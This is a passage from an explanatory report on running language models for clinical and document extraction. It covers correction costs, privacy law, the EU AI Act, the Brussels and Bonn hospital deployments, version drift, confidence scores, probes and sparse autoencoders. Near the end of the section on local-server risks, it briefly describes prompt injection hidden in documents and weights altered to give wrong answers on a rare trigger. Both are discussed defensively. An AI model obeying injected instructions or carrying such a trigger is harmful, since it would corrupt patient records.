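Mansuri and colleagues put the cost of building their model at $6, but that excludes the time people spent labelling reports to check it. Three senior radiologists each labelled the 100 test reports, and residents labelled another 100 used to choose the training settings. If each report took two minutes, the senior radiologists alone spent ten hours. Even at the $150 an hour that Patel and colleagues allow for an engineer, those ten hours would cost $1,500, about 250 times the stated build cost.

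An institution that uses an API also needs a labelled test set, so the cost of labelling one raises both totals without moving the break-even much. Only the trained model needs training labels, which can cost almost nothing if a stronger model writes them, as at Emory, or $6,000 if people do, as in the cheque example.

Each change of model also requires a new test, which limits how much an institution gains from falling prices. Suppose a hospital spends ten hours of staff time, at $150 an hour, rerunning the test, adjusting the prompt and reviewing the errors. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Luna saves $0.0023 per report, so the hospital would have to process about 640,000 reports to recover the $1,500. A hospital with 50,000 reports a year would be better off keeping GPT-4o, unless GPT-6 Luna is more accurate or the vendor withdraws GPT-4o.

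Running a model locally also requires work such as security updates, access controls, logging and repairs. Patel and colleagues warn that production systems with heavy review requirements typically need 3 to 10 times as much engineering as they estimated, for security, monitoring and retraining. At ten times, their $7,500 estimate would rise by $67,500, far more than a year's rent on the card. Some of this work, such as monitoring accuracy, is also necessary with an API.

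### The cost of correcting errors

Both studies leave out the cost of correcting the model's mistakes, which can exceed all the other costs combined. If a clerk paid $20 an hour takes 30 seconds to correct a cheque, each correction costs about 17 cents. The table adds this to each system's first-year costs at 100,000 cheques a month, based on the share of test cheques on which the system got at least one of the four fields wrong.

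| Option | Cheques right | Development and running | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, trained | 88.4% | $23,800 | $23,200 | $47,000 |
| GPT-4.1 reading the image | 45.4% | $9,800 | $109,200 | $119,000 |
| GPT-4.1 with separate text recognition | 40.7% | $11,600 | $118,600 | $130,200 |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B, trained | 46.7% | $23,800 | $106,600 | $130,400 |

SmolVLM2, the only model to pass the filters, is the most expensive of the four. The trained Qwen model becomes by far the cheapest, and it breaks even with GPT-4.1 reading the image at only about 21,000 cheques a month. These totals also assume that the clerk knows which cheques are wrong. If someone has to look at every cheque for ten seconds to find out, each option costs another $67,000 a year.

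Qwen's advantage depends on the cheques resembling its training data. It returned the same date for every Indian cheque, so a clerk would have had to correct the date on nearly all of them.

At Emory, the trained model got 85 reports completely right and GPT-4o got 86, so correction costs would have been almost equal. But even a small difference in accuracy can cost more than the API. If someone paid $60 an hour takes two minutes to correct a report, one extra wrong report in every 100 adds 2 cents to the average cost per report, about eight times GPT-4o's API fee per report.

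## Running the model inside the institution

An ordinary hospital that runs its own model usually does so to control its patient data, not to save money. The table follows the invented note about the 68-year-old woman through a vendor's API and through a local server, and lists who could read or keep it.

| Step | Vendor's API | Local server |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital software puts the note in a prompt | Staff with access to the record can read it | Same |
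| The prompt travels to the model | It leaves the hospital in encrypted form | It stays on the internal network |
| The model processes the text | Administrators at the vendor or its cloud host could in principle read it | The hospital's own administrators could read it |
| The service keeps records | The vendor may store prompts and answers for as long as the contract allows | The hospital decides what to log and for how long |
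| The answer comes back | The hospital stores the fields in its table | Same |

Encryption protects a note on its way to the vendor, but the vendor's servers normally have to decrypt it before the model can process it. A hospital that rents a graphics card from a cloud company controls the software and the logs, but its text is still on that company's machine.

### Privacy law and vendor contracts

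Neither American nor European privacy law generally requires a hospital to process patient data on its own machines. Saul Ewing's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* summarises federal guidance from October 2016 on HIPAA, the main American health-privacy law. The guidance treats a cloud company that handles identifiable patient data for a hospital as a "business associate". The hospital can use the company once both have signed a business associate agreement, which sets out how the company may use and disclose the data. Using the company without an agreement breaks the law, according to a separate summary from the legal publisher JD Supra. The guidance predates today's language models, but its reasoning covers any outside service that receives patient text.

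HIPAA doesn't prohibit storing patient data on servers abroad, although the law firm Hogan Lovells points out that a hospital has to consider their location in its risk analysis. The law also doesn't require a cloud company to let its customers audit it, according to ZwillGen, another law firm. A hospital that wants to inspect the vendor's safeguards has to negotiate that right.

Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a hospital pass patient data to an outside company under a contract that limits the company to the hospital's documented instructions, gives the hospital a right to audit, and requires the company to delete or return the data when the service ends. Further rules apply if the data leave the European Economic Area. Regional hosting, in which the vendor runs the model on European servers, makes these rules easier to meet, but American authorities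 may still be able to demand the data from an American vendor. Member states can also add their own conditions for health data.

Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026), in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, write that hospitals in many countries don't permit outside language models to process clinical data. These restrictions are often the hospitals' own policies, which can be stricter than the law.

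Other hospitals accept a vendor's terms. In July 2026, Sheba Medical Center in Israel agreed to introduce ChatGPT for Healthcare throughout the hospital, in OpenAI's first international deal of this kind. The terms include zero data retention and a promise not to train on the hospital's data (Pennic, 2026, *Sheba Medical Center Partners with OpenAI in First International ChatGPT for Healthcare*).

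Zero retention means the vendor doesn't store the text after answering. The text still passes through the vendor's servers, and the hospital can't easily verify that nothing stays there. The guarantee presumably doesn't cover the care protocols that Sheba is adding to the service, which has to store them somewhere. The deal is evidence that a major hospital found the terms acceptable, but Pennic gives no results on accuracy or security.

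Staff can also send patient data to services that the hospital hasn't approved. In November 2026, an American healthcare organisation blocked an AI tool after finding that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). A local model can't prevent this, but doctors have less reason to use unapproved services if the hospital provides an approved tool that is convenient.

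### An assistant inside the record system in Brussels

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built an assistant into Epic, the software that holds its patient records. The assistant uses Qwen3-235B on the hospital's own server. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe how it handles a question:

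1. A doctor opens the assistant from a patient's record. Epic issues an access token, a digital pass that covers only this patient and the data that the doctor is already allowed to see.
2. The software retrieves details such as allergies, medications and chronic conditions. It then adds up to 20 documents from the hospital's records, with a limit of 50,000 characters.
3. If the doctor wants, it also adds up to 10 recent documents from the regional health network and searches a local copy of selected medical literature.
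4. The model writes an answer, and the screen lists the documents it received so that the doctor can check them.

As an exception to local storage, the hospital keeps its guidelines in Microsoft's cloud. Griot and colleagues state that no patient data leave the hospital when the assistant searches the guidelines. A hospital that copies this design should check its search queries for patient details, since doctors may include them in their questions.

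The paper also states that the application stores no data beyond the session. But the assistant shows users their earlier conversations, and the team later sorted conversations by topic using each user's first message. The hospital must therefore have kept at least some of the text.

| | Pilot | Hospital-wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One month | 8 May to 13 October 2025 |
| Users | 28 senior physicians | 1,028 physicians, nurses and students |
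| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Regular users | 18 (daily) | 561 (at least weekly) |
| Ratings (positive/negative) | 25/22 | 90/100 |

Many people tried the assistant, but most used it lightly, averaging 14.5 conversations each over five months. The paper reports a median of one conversation per user per day among regular users. The median must count only the days when they used it, because 561 people with one conversation every day would have had more than 80,000 conversations. The most common purpose was looking up specific information (37% of conversations), followed by summarising (27%).

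Griot and colleagues deliberately did not measure time saved or effects on patients, and they did not check the answers systematically for accuracy. They relied on voluntary ratings, which covered 5.8% of answers in the pilot and less than 1% afterwards. Pilot users explained some of their negative ratings, and the problems they reported included six omissions, three misunderstandings, two factual errors and one invented statement. One doctor complained that the assistant couldn't access a patient's cancer history.

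The true number of errors was probably higher. In the Finnish test by Saukkoriipi and colleagues, clinicians found clinically significant errors in 2.9% of the best local model's answers. At that rate, about 24 of the 815 answers in the Brussels pilot would have contained such errors, though the comparison is rough because the models and questions differed. The Finnish team also found that rewording a question could turn a correct answer into a clinically significant error. Doctors who ask each question only once would have no way to notice this.

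Griot and colleagues suggest checking random samples of conversations. Checking is easier for extraction into fixed fields, because a hospital can have someone label a few dozen new documents each month and compare the labels with the model's output.

### How Bonn isolated its model

Nowak and colleagues warn that local hosting doesn't rule out leaks, because the software may have flaws, someone may configure it badly, or a downloaded component may contain malicious code. At University Hospital Bonn, the team therefore designed its system on the assumption that an attacker might already control part of it. The system ran the 671-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, in compressed form, on one server with eight graphics cards. It had several layers of protection:

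1. An entry point accepts connections only from the hospital's internal network.
2. The chat program and the model run in containers, which are sealed-off software environments, on a network with no route to the outside.
3. A firewall on the host machine blocks outgoing traffic. Because the rules sit outside the containers, malicious code inside a container can't simply switch them off.
4. Narrow exceptions, which the team calls airlocks, allow necessary connections. For example, the system can contact the hospital's user directory to check a login, but only at a fixed internal address.
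5. A monitor keeps testing whether a forbidden connection has become possible and shuts the containers down if it has.

The team also wrote automated tests that check the firewall rules and try to reach public websites from inside the containers. The system passed all of them, and the monitor detected no breach during the week-long pilot. These results are good evidence that the barriers worked as designed, but weaker evidence that they would stop a skilled attacker, because the team wrote the tests itself and there may have been no attacks during the pilot.

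Running the model locally didn't spare the team a long approval process. Five parts of the hospital had to agree before it could process patient data with names and other identifying details:

| Body | What it required or provided |
|---|---|
| Board of directors | Provided funding and formal permission |
| Data protection officer | An assessment of data flows and safeguards, and deletion of chats after at most 30 days |
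| Information security officer | A live audit and a document describing the software and its security |
| Works council, which represents staff | Voluntary use and no usage statistics for monitoring employees |
| Compliance department | Human oversight and a training course that staff must complete before they can log in |

### What the Bonn radiologists found

For one week in July 2025, 22 radiologists could use ten ready-made prompts in their daily work. Afterwards, they rated the output and reported any critical errors, meaning errors that could harm a patient if left uncorrected. The table shows eight of the ten tasks.

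| Task | Users | Median quality (0–10) | Users who reported critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating text | 2 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Correcting grammar and style | 13 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Simplifying a report for patients | 7 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Putting a CT report into a template | 5 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Suggesting diagnosis codes | 9 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Reviewing a report and suggesting improvements | 18 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Writing emails | 5 | 7.0 | 0 |
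| Drafting a report's conclusion | 16 | 6.0 | 3 |

Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model was better at transforming existing text than at open-ended writing. The quality ratings support this, since drafted conclusions scored lowest. The error reports are much weaker evidence. Three of 16 users reported critical errors in conclusions, compared with 2 of 18 for report improvements, and nobody reported one in emails, which are also fairly open-ended. The groups were also small. None of the seven people who used the model to simplify reports had a critical error, but there would be a 6% chance of that even if a third of all users would run into one.

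The template and coding tasks are closest to information extraction. Radiologists saw great potential in automatic coding but reported that checking the suggested codes took nearly as much effort as looking them up.

The system later became an official service for a hospital with more than 10,000 employees. It never handled more than two requests at once during the pilot, so the pilot provides little evidence of how it performs at that scale.

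### Risks that remain on a local server

In Brussels, the assistant inherits each doctor's access rights. An extraction program that works through thousands of records overnight has no user whose rights it could inherit. The hospital has to give it a separate account, limited to the documents the project needs, and control who can see the results. Otherwise, staff could use the program to read about patients whose records Epic would hide from them.

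A server that logs its prompts keeps a second copy of patient data outside the record system's access controls, because every prompt contains all or part of a note. The 30-day limit in Bonn reduces this risk, but the hospital also has to check the logs of the model server, the network software and any backups.

Software is harder to update on an isolated server because the server can't download new versions. Staff have to bring in each one, and it could contain malicious code or accidentally undo a security setting. Bonn's automated tests can detect when an update has changed a setting. If the hospital avoids updates, anyone who gets onto the internal network can exploit known flaws.

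Downloaded weights can also be a risk, because some file formats can contain code that runs when the software loads the model. A hospital can choose a format that stores only numbers and check that its copy matches the developer's. Isolating the model should stop hidden code from sending data out, but it doesn't show whether someone has altered the weights to produce wrong answers. Testing the model on the hospital's own documents would expose frequent errors but might miss one that only a rare phrase triggers.

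Documents can also contain hidden instructions that manipulate the model, an attack called prompt injection. Nowak and colleagues suggest that a future local agent would be less exposed to it because the agent would read only trusted internal data, but hospital records include letters from outside, as the Brussels system shows. Blocking outgoing traffic makes it harder for an attacker to steal data this way but doesn't prevent a false entry in the table.

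A hospital that fine-tunes a model and then shares it may disclose patient data even if the training documents never leave the hospital. Models can memorise passages from their training text, and anyone who holds the weights can try as many prompts as they like to recover them. Sharing only the small file that LoRA produces doesn't solve the problem, because that file contains what the model learned from the documents. The risk is probably lower for a model trained to output a few yes/no fields than for one trained to write notes. A hospital that plans to share a model should remove identifying details before training and test whether the model reproduces training text. If it can't do this, it should protect the weights as carefully as patient records.

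### What the EU AI Act requires of a hospital

The AI Act doesn't require local processing either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, confirms that the GDPR still applies alongside it. The act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A deployer's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems.

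A system can be high-risk because it is a medical device. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide to official EU guidance, explains that most AI devices that need approval from an outside assessor are high-risk. Devices that a hospital develops for itself are exempt, according to reuschlaw's *Interplay between MDR/IVDR and AIA in AI-assisted medical devices (MDAI)*, though they must still meet other requirements. The Brussels hospital registered its assistant with the Belgian medicines agency as an in-house device and chose to follow the high-risk rules anyway. A tool that only fills a research table may not be a medical device, but one that informs treatment probably is.

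A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the act, such as university admissions or sorting emergency patients by urgency. Many extraction tools could fall outside this category, because the act exempts narrow procedural tasks that pose no significant risk, and its preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people. The law firm Cooley notes that a provider relying on the exemption still has to register the system in an EU database.

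The dates now in force are:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Supporting staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses that the act lists | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already in use before these last two dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The regulation sets the 2030 deadline in a paragraph about existing systems, so a public hospital shouldn't assume that a new system can wait until then, although Cooley presents it as a general deadline for public authorities.

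Under the July amendment, hospitals also no longer have to ensure that staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, only to take measures that support it. Bonn's compulsory course should easily meet this standard.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists what the deployer of a high-risk system, here the hospital, must do. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign trained people to oversee it. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately, and tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing the system at work. A hospital that is a public authority must check that the system is in the EU database where registration is required.

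The hospital must also keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. This duty covers only logs under the hospital's control, so a hospital that runs the model itself has more to keep than one whose vendor holds the logs. Bonn's system deletes chats within 30 days. If such a system became high-risk, the hospital would have to decide which records to keep. It might log times, users and model versions without the patient text.

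Building a system can also make a hospital its provider. Bonn's compliance department classified the hospital as a deployer, but this is open to question. The act's definition of a provider, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, includes an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. The Bonn team built its own system around a downloaded model, and the hospital now offers it as an official service. The distinction matters little while the system only supports work on texts. The hospital might have to meet a provider's much heavier duties if it later used the system for a high-risk purpose. These include technical documentation and a formal assessment of the system's compliance with the act.

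## Keeping a fixed version and inspecting the model's internals

A hospital that holds a model's weights can run the same version years later and examine the calculations behind an answer. The vendor of a proprietary model decides how long each version stays available and normally keeps those calculations hidden.

### Why a registry needs the same extractor throughout

A registry collects the same fields for years so that researchers can compare years. Suppose a hospital fills its registry with Qwen 2 72B and later upgrades to Qwen 2.5 72B. In the test by Mukherjee and colleagues, the newer version had lower recall (58.4% against 68.5%) and higher precision (80.9% against 76.7%). For every 1,000 conditions present, the older version would report about 893 (685 / 0.767) and the newer one about 722 (584 / 0.809). The registry would record 19% fewer conditions even if patients' health had not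 changed.

If the hospital used either version throughout, each year's total would be wrong by about the same share, so the trend would be right. This works only while the documents stay similar. A new report template or an unfamiliar drug name can change the error rate of an unchanged model, so the registry still needs a fresh sample of human labels from time to time.

### When a vendor changes or retires a model

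*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 did much better in June. The researchers attributed part of GPT-4's fall to a weaker response to prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 50% if half the numbers were prime, so GPT-4's default answer may have changed more than its ability. Either kind of change would disrupt a registry. *ChatLog* (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks every month and every day, to catch changes that a comparison of two dates could miss.

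Customers can now often choose a dated version of a model. The NIH team, for example, used two models that were both sold as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and recorded them as 20240620 and 20241022. Choosing a dated version should prevent unannounced changes, but the customer can't check what the vendor runs, and the vendor can still retire that version.

Mansuri and colleagues write that a hosted model is "not a fixed instrument" and that vendors deprecate versions within months, so hospitals must keep repeating their validation. Some models last longer. GPT-4o was still on one cloud company's price list in December 2026, more than two years after its release. But a registry meant to run for ten years will outlast almost any version on sale, so the hospital should find out how much notice the vendor gives before withdrawing a version.

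Before the provider retires a version, the hospital can run it and its replacement on the same few hundred documents and compare the counts. It can also reprocess the whole archive with the new model, which is often the simplest solution because 100,000 short reports cost only about $244 at GPT-4o's prices. The hospital then has to validate the new output, reapply any corrections that staff made to the old one and explain why published figures have changed. It also can't reproduce the old results if an auditor asks how the model reached them. With an open-weight model, the hospital avoids this problem by keeping a copy of the weights and the software.

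### Why the same model can give different answers

A model produces text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then chooses one. The temperature setting controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0, the software always chooses the most probable token, so the same document should produce the same answer each time.

In practice, a fixed model may still give different outputs for the same input, because computers round numbers. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds up billions of numbers, and the order of the additions depends on the graphics card, the software and how many documents the card processes together (the batch size). If two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is more probable,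 and every later token may then change too.

*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a system for land registers in Bangladesh. The team always took the most probable token. Processing eight pages at a time instead of one changed scores on the full test sets by at most 0.1 points, but lowered one model's score on a 200-page sample from 92.5% to 91.9%. API customers may have less control. Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't accept a temperature of 0, so the team had to use its default sampling.

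Short answers in a fixed format leave little room for variation. Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, ran a local Qwen model on 2,073 Hungarian pathology reports, with a typical output of about 63 tokens. Three runs at a temperature of 0.1 gave nearly identical results. Repeatable results can still be wrong, and accuracy varied by field. The model matched the registry on sex in 99.5% of reports but on tumour size in only 78.1%.

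Other changes to a local system can affect results far more than batch size. Compressing Llama 3.1 70B to 8 bits lowered its accuracy on the Finnish records by about 30 points. On the land registers, one trained model's score rose from 89.9% to 93.0% when it read the images at a higher resolution.

Besides keeping the weights, the hospital therefore has to record how it compressed them, any LoRA file, the prompt, the generation settings, the software versions, the type of graphics card, the batch size and any step that prepares the documents. Mukherjee and colleagues, for instance, report their model server and its version (vLLM 0.7.3), the temperature and the maximum answer length. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, shows whether someone has replaced the weights file. For an API, the hospital should record the dated model name, the settings and the date of each request.

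Security updates and broken hardware will eventually force some changes. If the hospital keeps a fixed set of documents with their old outputs, it can run the model on those documents again after each change and see which fields differ.

### Tools for inspecting an extraction

The tools below are in order of how far they reach into the model.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed |
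|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token in the answer | A confidence score for each field | Some APIs, or the weights |
| Probe | Internal activations and examples of right and wrong answers | An estimate of whether a new answer is wrong | The weights |
| Attribution | The document and an extracted value | The passages that most affected the value | The weights for most methods |
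| Sparse autoencoder | Internal activations | A short list of active features, which people can try to name | The weights |

Activations are the numbers a model calculates at each layer while it processes text. Unlike the weights, they change with every document.

### Confidence from token probabilities

A field's value often takes several tokens, so the software has to combine their probabilities into one score. *MARS* (2025), a paper on models that review one another's answers, gives a common formula. For a value with *n* tokens that have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

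confidence = exp((log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Suppose a model reads a four-digit plot number with one token per digit, and the probabilities are 0.99, 0.99, 0.55 and 0.99. The mean of the logarithms is −0.157, and exp(−0.157) is about 0.85. A score of 0.85 looks fairly safe, although the third digit had a probability of only 0.55.

Averaging token confidence can also hide errors in medical terms. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) describes a wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", that was five tokens long. The model's confidence was very low for the first token, "Ant", but that token almost determined the other four, so the average was 0.754.

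Munim and colleagues used AUROC to compare several ways of combining the probabilities. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Score used for a register's index page | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First token of each field | 0.525 |
| Mean over tokens | 0.927 |
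| Lowest token probability | 0.946 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.949 |

The first token's probability was a poor guide because a misread digit can be anywhere in the number. Earlier work on other documents had found it more useful than the mean probability, which makes sense if most of the uncertainty is at the start, as in the wrong diagnosis. The lowest token probability catches both kinds of error. Researchers don't always specify which score they used, as the examples in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) show, so a threshold from one paper may not apply to another system.

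A hospital can use the model's confidence to decide which fields people should check. Suppose 10,000 extracted fields contain 500 errors, and the least confident 10% of fields contain 60% of the errors. If staff check those 1,000 fields and notice every error, they will find 300, compared with about 50 if they check 1,000 fields at random. The other 9,000 fields will still contain 200 errors, a rate of 2.2% compared with 5% across all 10,000 before checking.

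### How a land office uses confidence scores

The Bangladeshi system uses this kind of triage. The registers contain personal data that are not allowed to leave government offices, so a fine-tuned Qwen model with 3 billion weights runs on one 16 GB graphics card. It scored 95.0% on index pages from villages outside its training data, compared with 78.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 with two worked examples.

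The system works in four steps:

1. The model drafts the record, and the software saves the lowest token probability in each field.
2. If every field reaches 0.99 and no rule has found a problem, such as a duplicate plot number, the page goes to a quick check.
3. All other pages go to a full review, in which a member of staff compares each field with the scan.
4. A second person approves every record.

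Among the test pages, 2,702 index pages (53%) reached the 0.99 threshold and went to the quick check. Only 19 of them contained an error. The threshold was much less useful for the owners' names and addresses, because text that long almost never reached it.

The results also varied between villages. In 5 of the 15 test villages, fewer than 99% of the pages sent to the quick check were fully correct. Munim and colleagues had chosen the 0.99 threshold after looking at pages from some of the test villages, so they also tried choosing a threshold on separate villages. The lowest threshold that gave 99% accuracy on those villages gave 98.7% on the test villages. They recommend a stricter threshold and an audit whenever the system starts on a new village.

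In a small timing study, four operators processed index pages 3.0 times as fast with the system as by typing. Most of the gain came from having a draft to correct, since operators were 2.9 times as fast even on pages sent to full review. Confidence mattered more for complete land records, where operators were 4.7 times as fast with the quick check and 1.9 times as fast with full review. The team did not measure whether staff would start approving confident drafts without checking them, which is an obvious risk over months of use.

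### Why confidence needs calibrating

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so about 90% of fields with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The researcher groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For example, a model might have an average confidence of 0.95 on 600 fields and get 90% of them right, and an average confidence of 0.70 on another 400 and get 75% right. Both gaps are 0.05, so the ECE is 0.05.

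Accurate models can be badly calibrated. When Saukkoriipi and colleagues turned their questions about Finnish records into multiple choice, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B had similar accuracy (95.7% and 95.0%), but their expected calibration errors (ECE) were 0.123 and 0.039. A hospital that switched between them without changing its confidence threshold could send far more or far fewer fields to its staff for review.

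To calibrate a model, researchers compare its scores with correct answers on a labelled sample and fit a curve that converts each score into a realistic probability. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) did this for a local Qwen model with 9 billion weights and reached an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.002. The result came from synthetic notes, which are cleaner than real ones, so a hospital should expect a higher error.

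Calibrating scores with a single rising curve doesn't change their order, so in the example with 10,000 fields, staff would check the same 1,000 with or without it. They need calibration to estimate how many errors remain in the other 9,000, and to compare fields when the same score implies different chances of error. The Emory classification head, for instance, ranked labels well (AUROC 0.968), but the best cut-offs on the validation reports ranged from 0.05 to 0.85 depending on the label.

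### What a customer can do through an API

Some vendors return token probabilities, so this kind of triage doesn't always require open weights. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) obtained them from GPT-4o through its API and tested whether they could identify wrong fields on business invoices. About 27% of the fields were wrong. The mean log-probability reached an AUROC of 0.705, far below the results on land registers.

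One reason is that a model may copy an error in its input with a probability close to 1, for example when text-recognition software misreads an 8 as a 3. Kumar, who works at a company that develops document-processing software, combined the probabilities with measures of scan quality and a second reading of the invoice, which raised the AUROC to 0.928.

Kumar concludes that the document causes most errors and that its quality is a better warning sign than the model's uncertainty, but the evidence is thin. A classifier that used several statistics from both readings' token probabilities, including the lowest probability, scored 0.880, while one that used only text-recognition signals scored 0.896. The test had only 267 fields, too few to show which classifier is better. The 0.705 score seems to be low largely because of averaging.

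If an API returns only text, the customer can either ask the model to state its confidence or run it several times and check whether the answers agree. On Kumar's invoices, GPT-4o's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.692, while agreement across five runs had an AUROC of 0.744 at five times the cost. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) reports a higher AUROC for stated confidence, 0.845, using Claude Sonnet 5 on receipts. The difference in documents or in models could explain the gap.

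Staff corrections are another source of confidence scores, and they work with any model. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested this for working out the sequence of treatments that cancer patients had received. The software gave a patient a high score if doctors had agreed with the model on similar patients. In a simulation, using these scores to choose which patients to check achieved a 5% error rate with 46% less checking than random choice and 28% less than using the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence therefore required about 25% less checking than random choice (0.54 / 0.72 = 0.75), a modest reduction at almost no cost.

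### Probes that predict errors

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It can detect signs of an error that don't appear in the text, because a model sometimes represents the right answer internally but outputs a wrong one.

Chao, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Deep Dive*, used probes to find errors in tables that a local Qwen model with 30 billion weights had extracted from documents. Their method works like this:

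1. The model extracts some entries, and people or stronger models mark each one right or wrong.
2. The software saves the activations for the tokens of each value. It takes their average and maximum at each layer, so that long and short values produce lists of the same length.
3. It trains a small classifier for each layer on 50 marked entries.
4. It uses another 150 marked entries to set the rule for combining the classifiers, based on how many errors the user is willing to miss.
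5. On new documents, it flags suspicious cells for someone to check and correct.

On filings to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), correction raised accuracy from 96.5% to 99.0%. Out of 1,000 cells, 35 would have been wrong at first. The probes would flag about 25 of these, along with 31 correct cells, so someone would check 56 cells and leave 10 errors. This is efficient, but the method needs 200 marked entries, and the FDA tables averaged only about 100 rows per query. The method makes more sense for an archive with many thousands of documents.

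Chao and colleagues compared ways of combining probes, so their results don't show whether probes find more errors than token probabilities do. A hospital should try token probabilities first because, unlike probes, they require no training.

Probes may also fail on unfamiliar documents. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect wrong answers to medical questions worked within one dataset but were not reliable enough to use alone on another. A hospital would therefore have to test a probe on each type of document. It would also have to train a new probe whenever it replaced the model, because the new model's activations would have different meanings.

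### Tracing a value back to the text

Attribution estimates which parts of a document led to an extracted value. Some methods calculate how strongly a small change to each input token would affect the output, which requires the weights. A simpler method removes one sentence at a time and runs the model again. In the invented note about the 68-year-old woman, the model wrongly marked cancer as present. If removing the sentence about her father changed the answer, that sentence probably caused the error. Anyone can do this through an API, but a note with 100 sentences takes 100 extra runs. The method can also mislead if the note states the same fact twice, because removing either sentence alone changes nothing.

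Most hospitals could start with a simpler check. They can prompt the model to give a short quotation with each value, then use ordinary software to search for it in the note, as the NIH team did. Vera Zúñiga's system rejects any value whose quotation doesn't match the note exactly and marks the field as unknown. It keeps "unknown" separate from "absent" because treating missing findings as normal can put patients in too low a risk category. In 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, it did so for 8.5% of patients, compared with 0.1% when the software requested the missing facts that could change the result from a simulated clinician.

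The quotation check works with any model and catches invented evidence. It doesn't catch a real passage that the model has misinterpreted, such as "Father died of colon cancer". It also doesn't prove that the quoted passage led to the answer, because the model may have reached the answer in some other way and then chosen a plausible quotation.

### Splitting activations into readable features

A single activation is hard to interpret because it usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once:

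*h* ≈ *Wz* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *z* is a much longer list of feature strengths that are mostly zero, and *W* and *b* convert the features back into activations. Researchers train the network to reproduce *h* with as few active features as possible. They then try to name each feature by looking at which texts activate it. For example, a discharge note about a heart attack might activate one feature for heart disease and another for emergency admission. *Beyond Label Attention* (2024) applied the method to medical billing codes.

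Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for medical features in 11 open-weight Qwen and Gemma models. They took 8,617 discharge notes from the same Boston collection as the NIH study and grouped them by main billing code into 17 broad areas, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. For each area, they measured how well the best single feature separated that area's notes from the others.

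| | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best single feature, Qwen models | 0.80–0.92 |
| Best single feature, Gemma models | 0.70–0.90 |
| Ordinary probe, ten of the 11 models | 0.90–0.93 |

The features responded to more than disease names. Of the ten best features for a disease area, only two or three were active when the Qwen models read a diagnosis alone, such as "acute myocardial infarction", and almost none were active on text about sport or geography. Strengthening the features for a disease area changed the models' answers, which suggests that the models use them. In one test, the Qwen models made 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases when these features were strengthened.

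An ordinary probe still separated the notes at least as well as any single feature, so the main advantage of sparse autoencoders is that people can interpret the features. This advantage is unproven for extraction because "circulatory disease" is far broader than a typical field, such as whether a patient has atrial fibrillation, and the study did not test whether the features could reveal a wrongly extracted value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders at both detecting concepts and changing a model's behaviour.

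### Whether open weights make a model transparent

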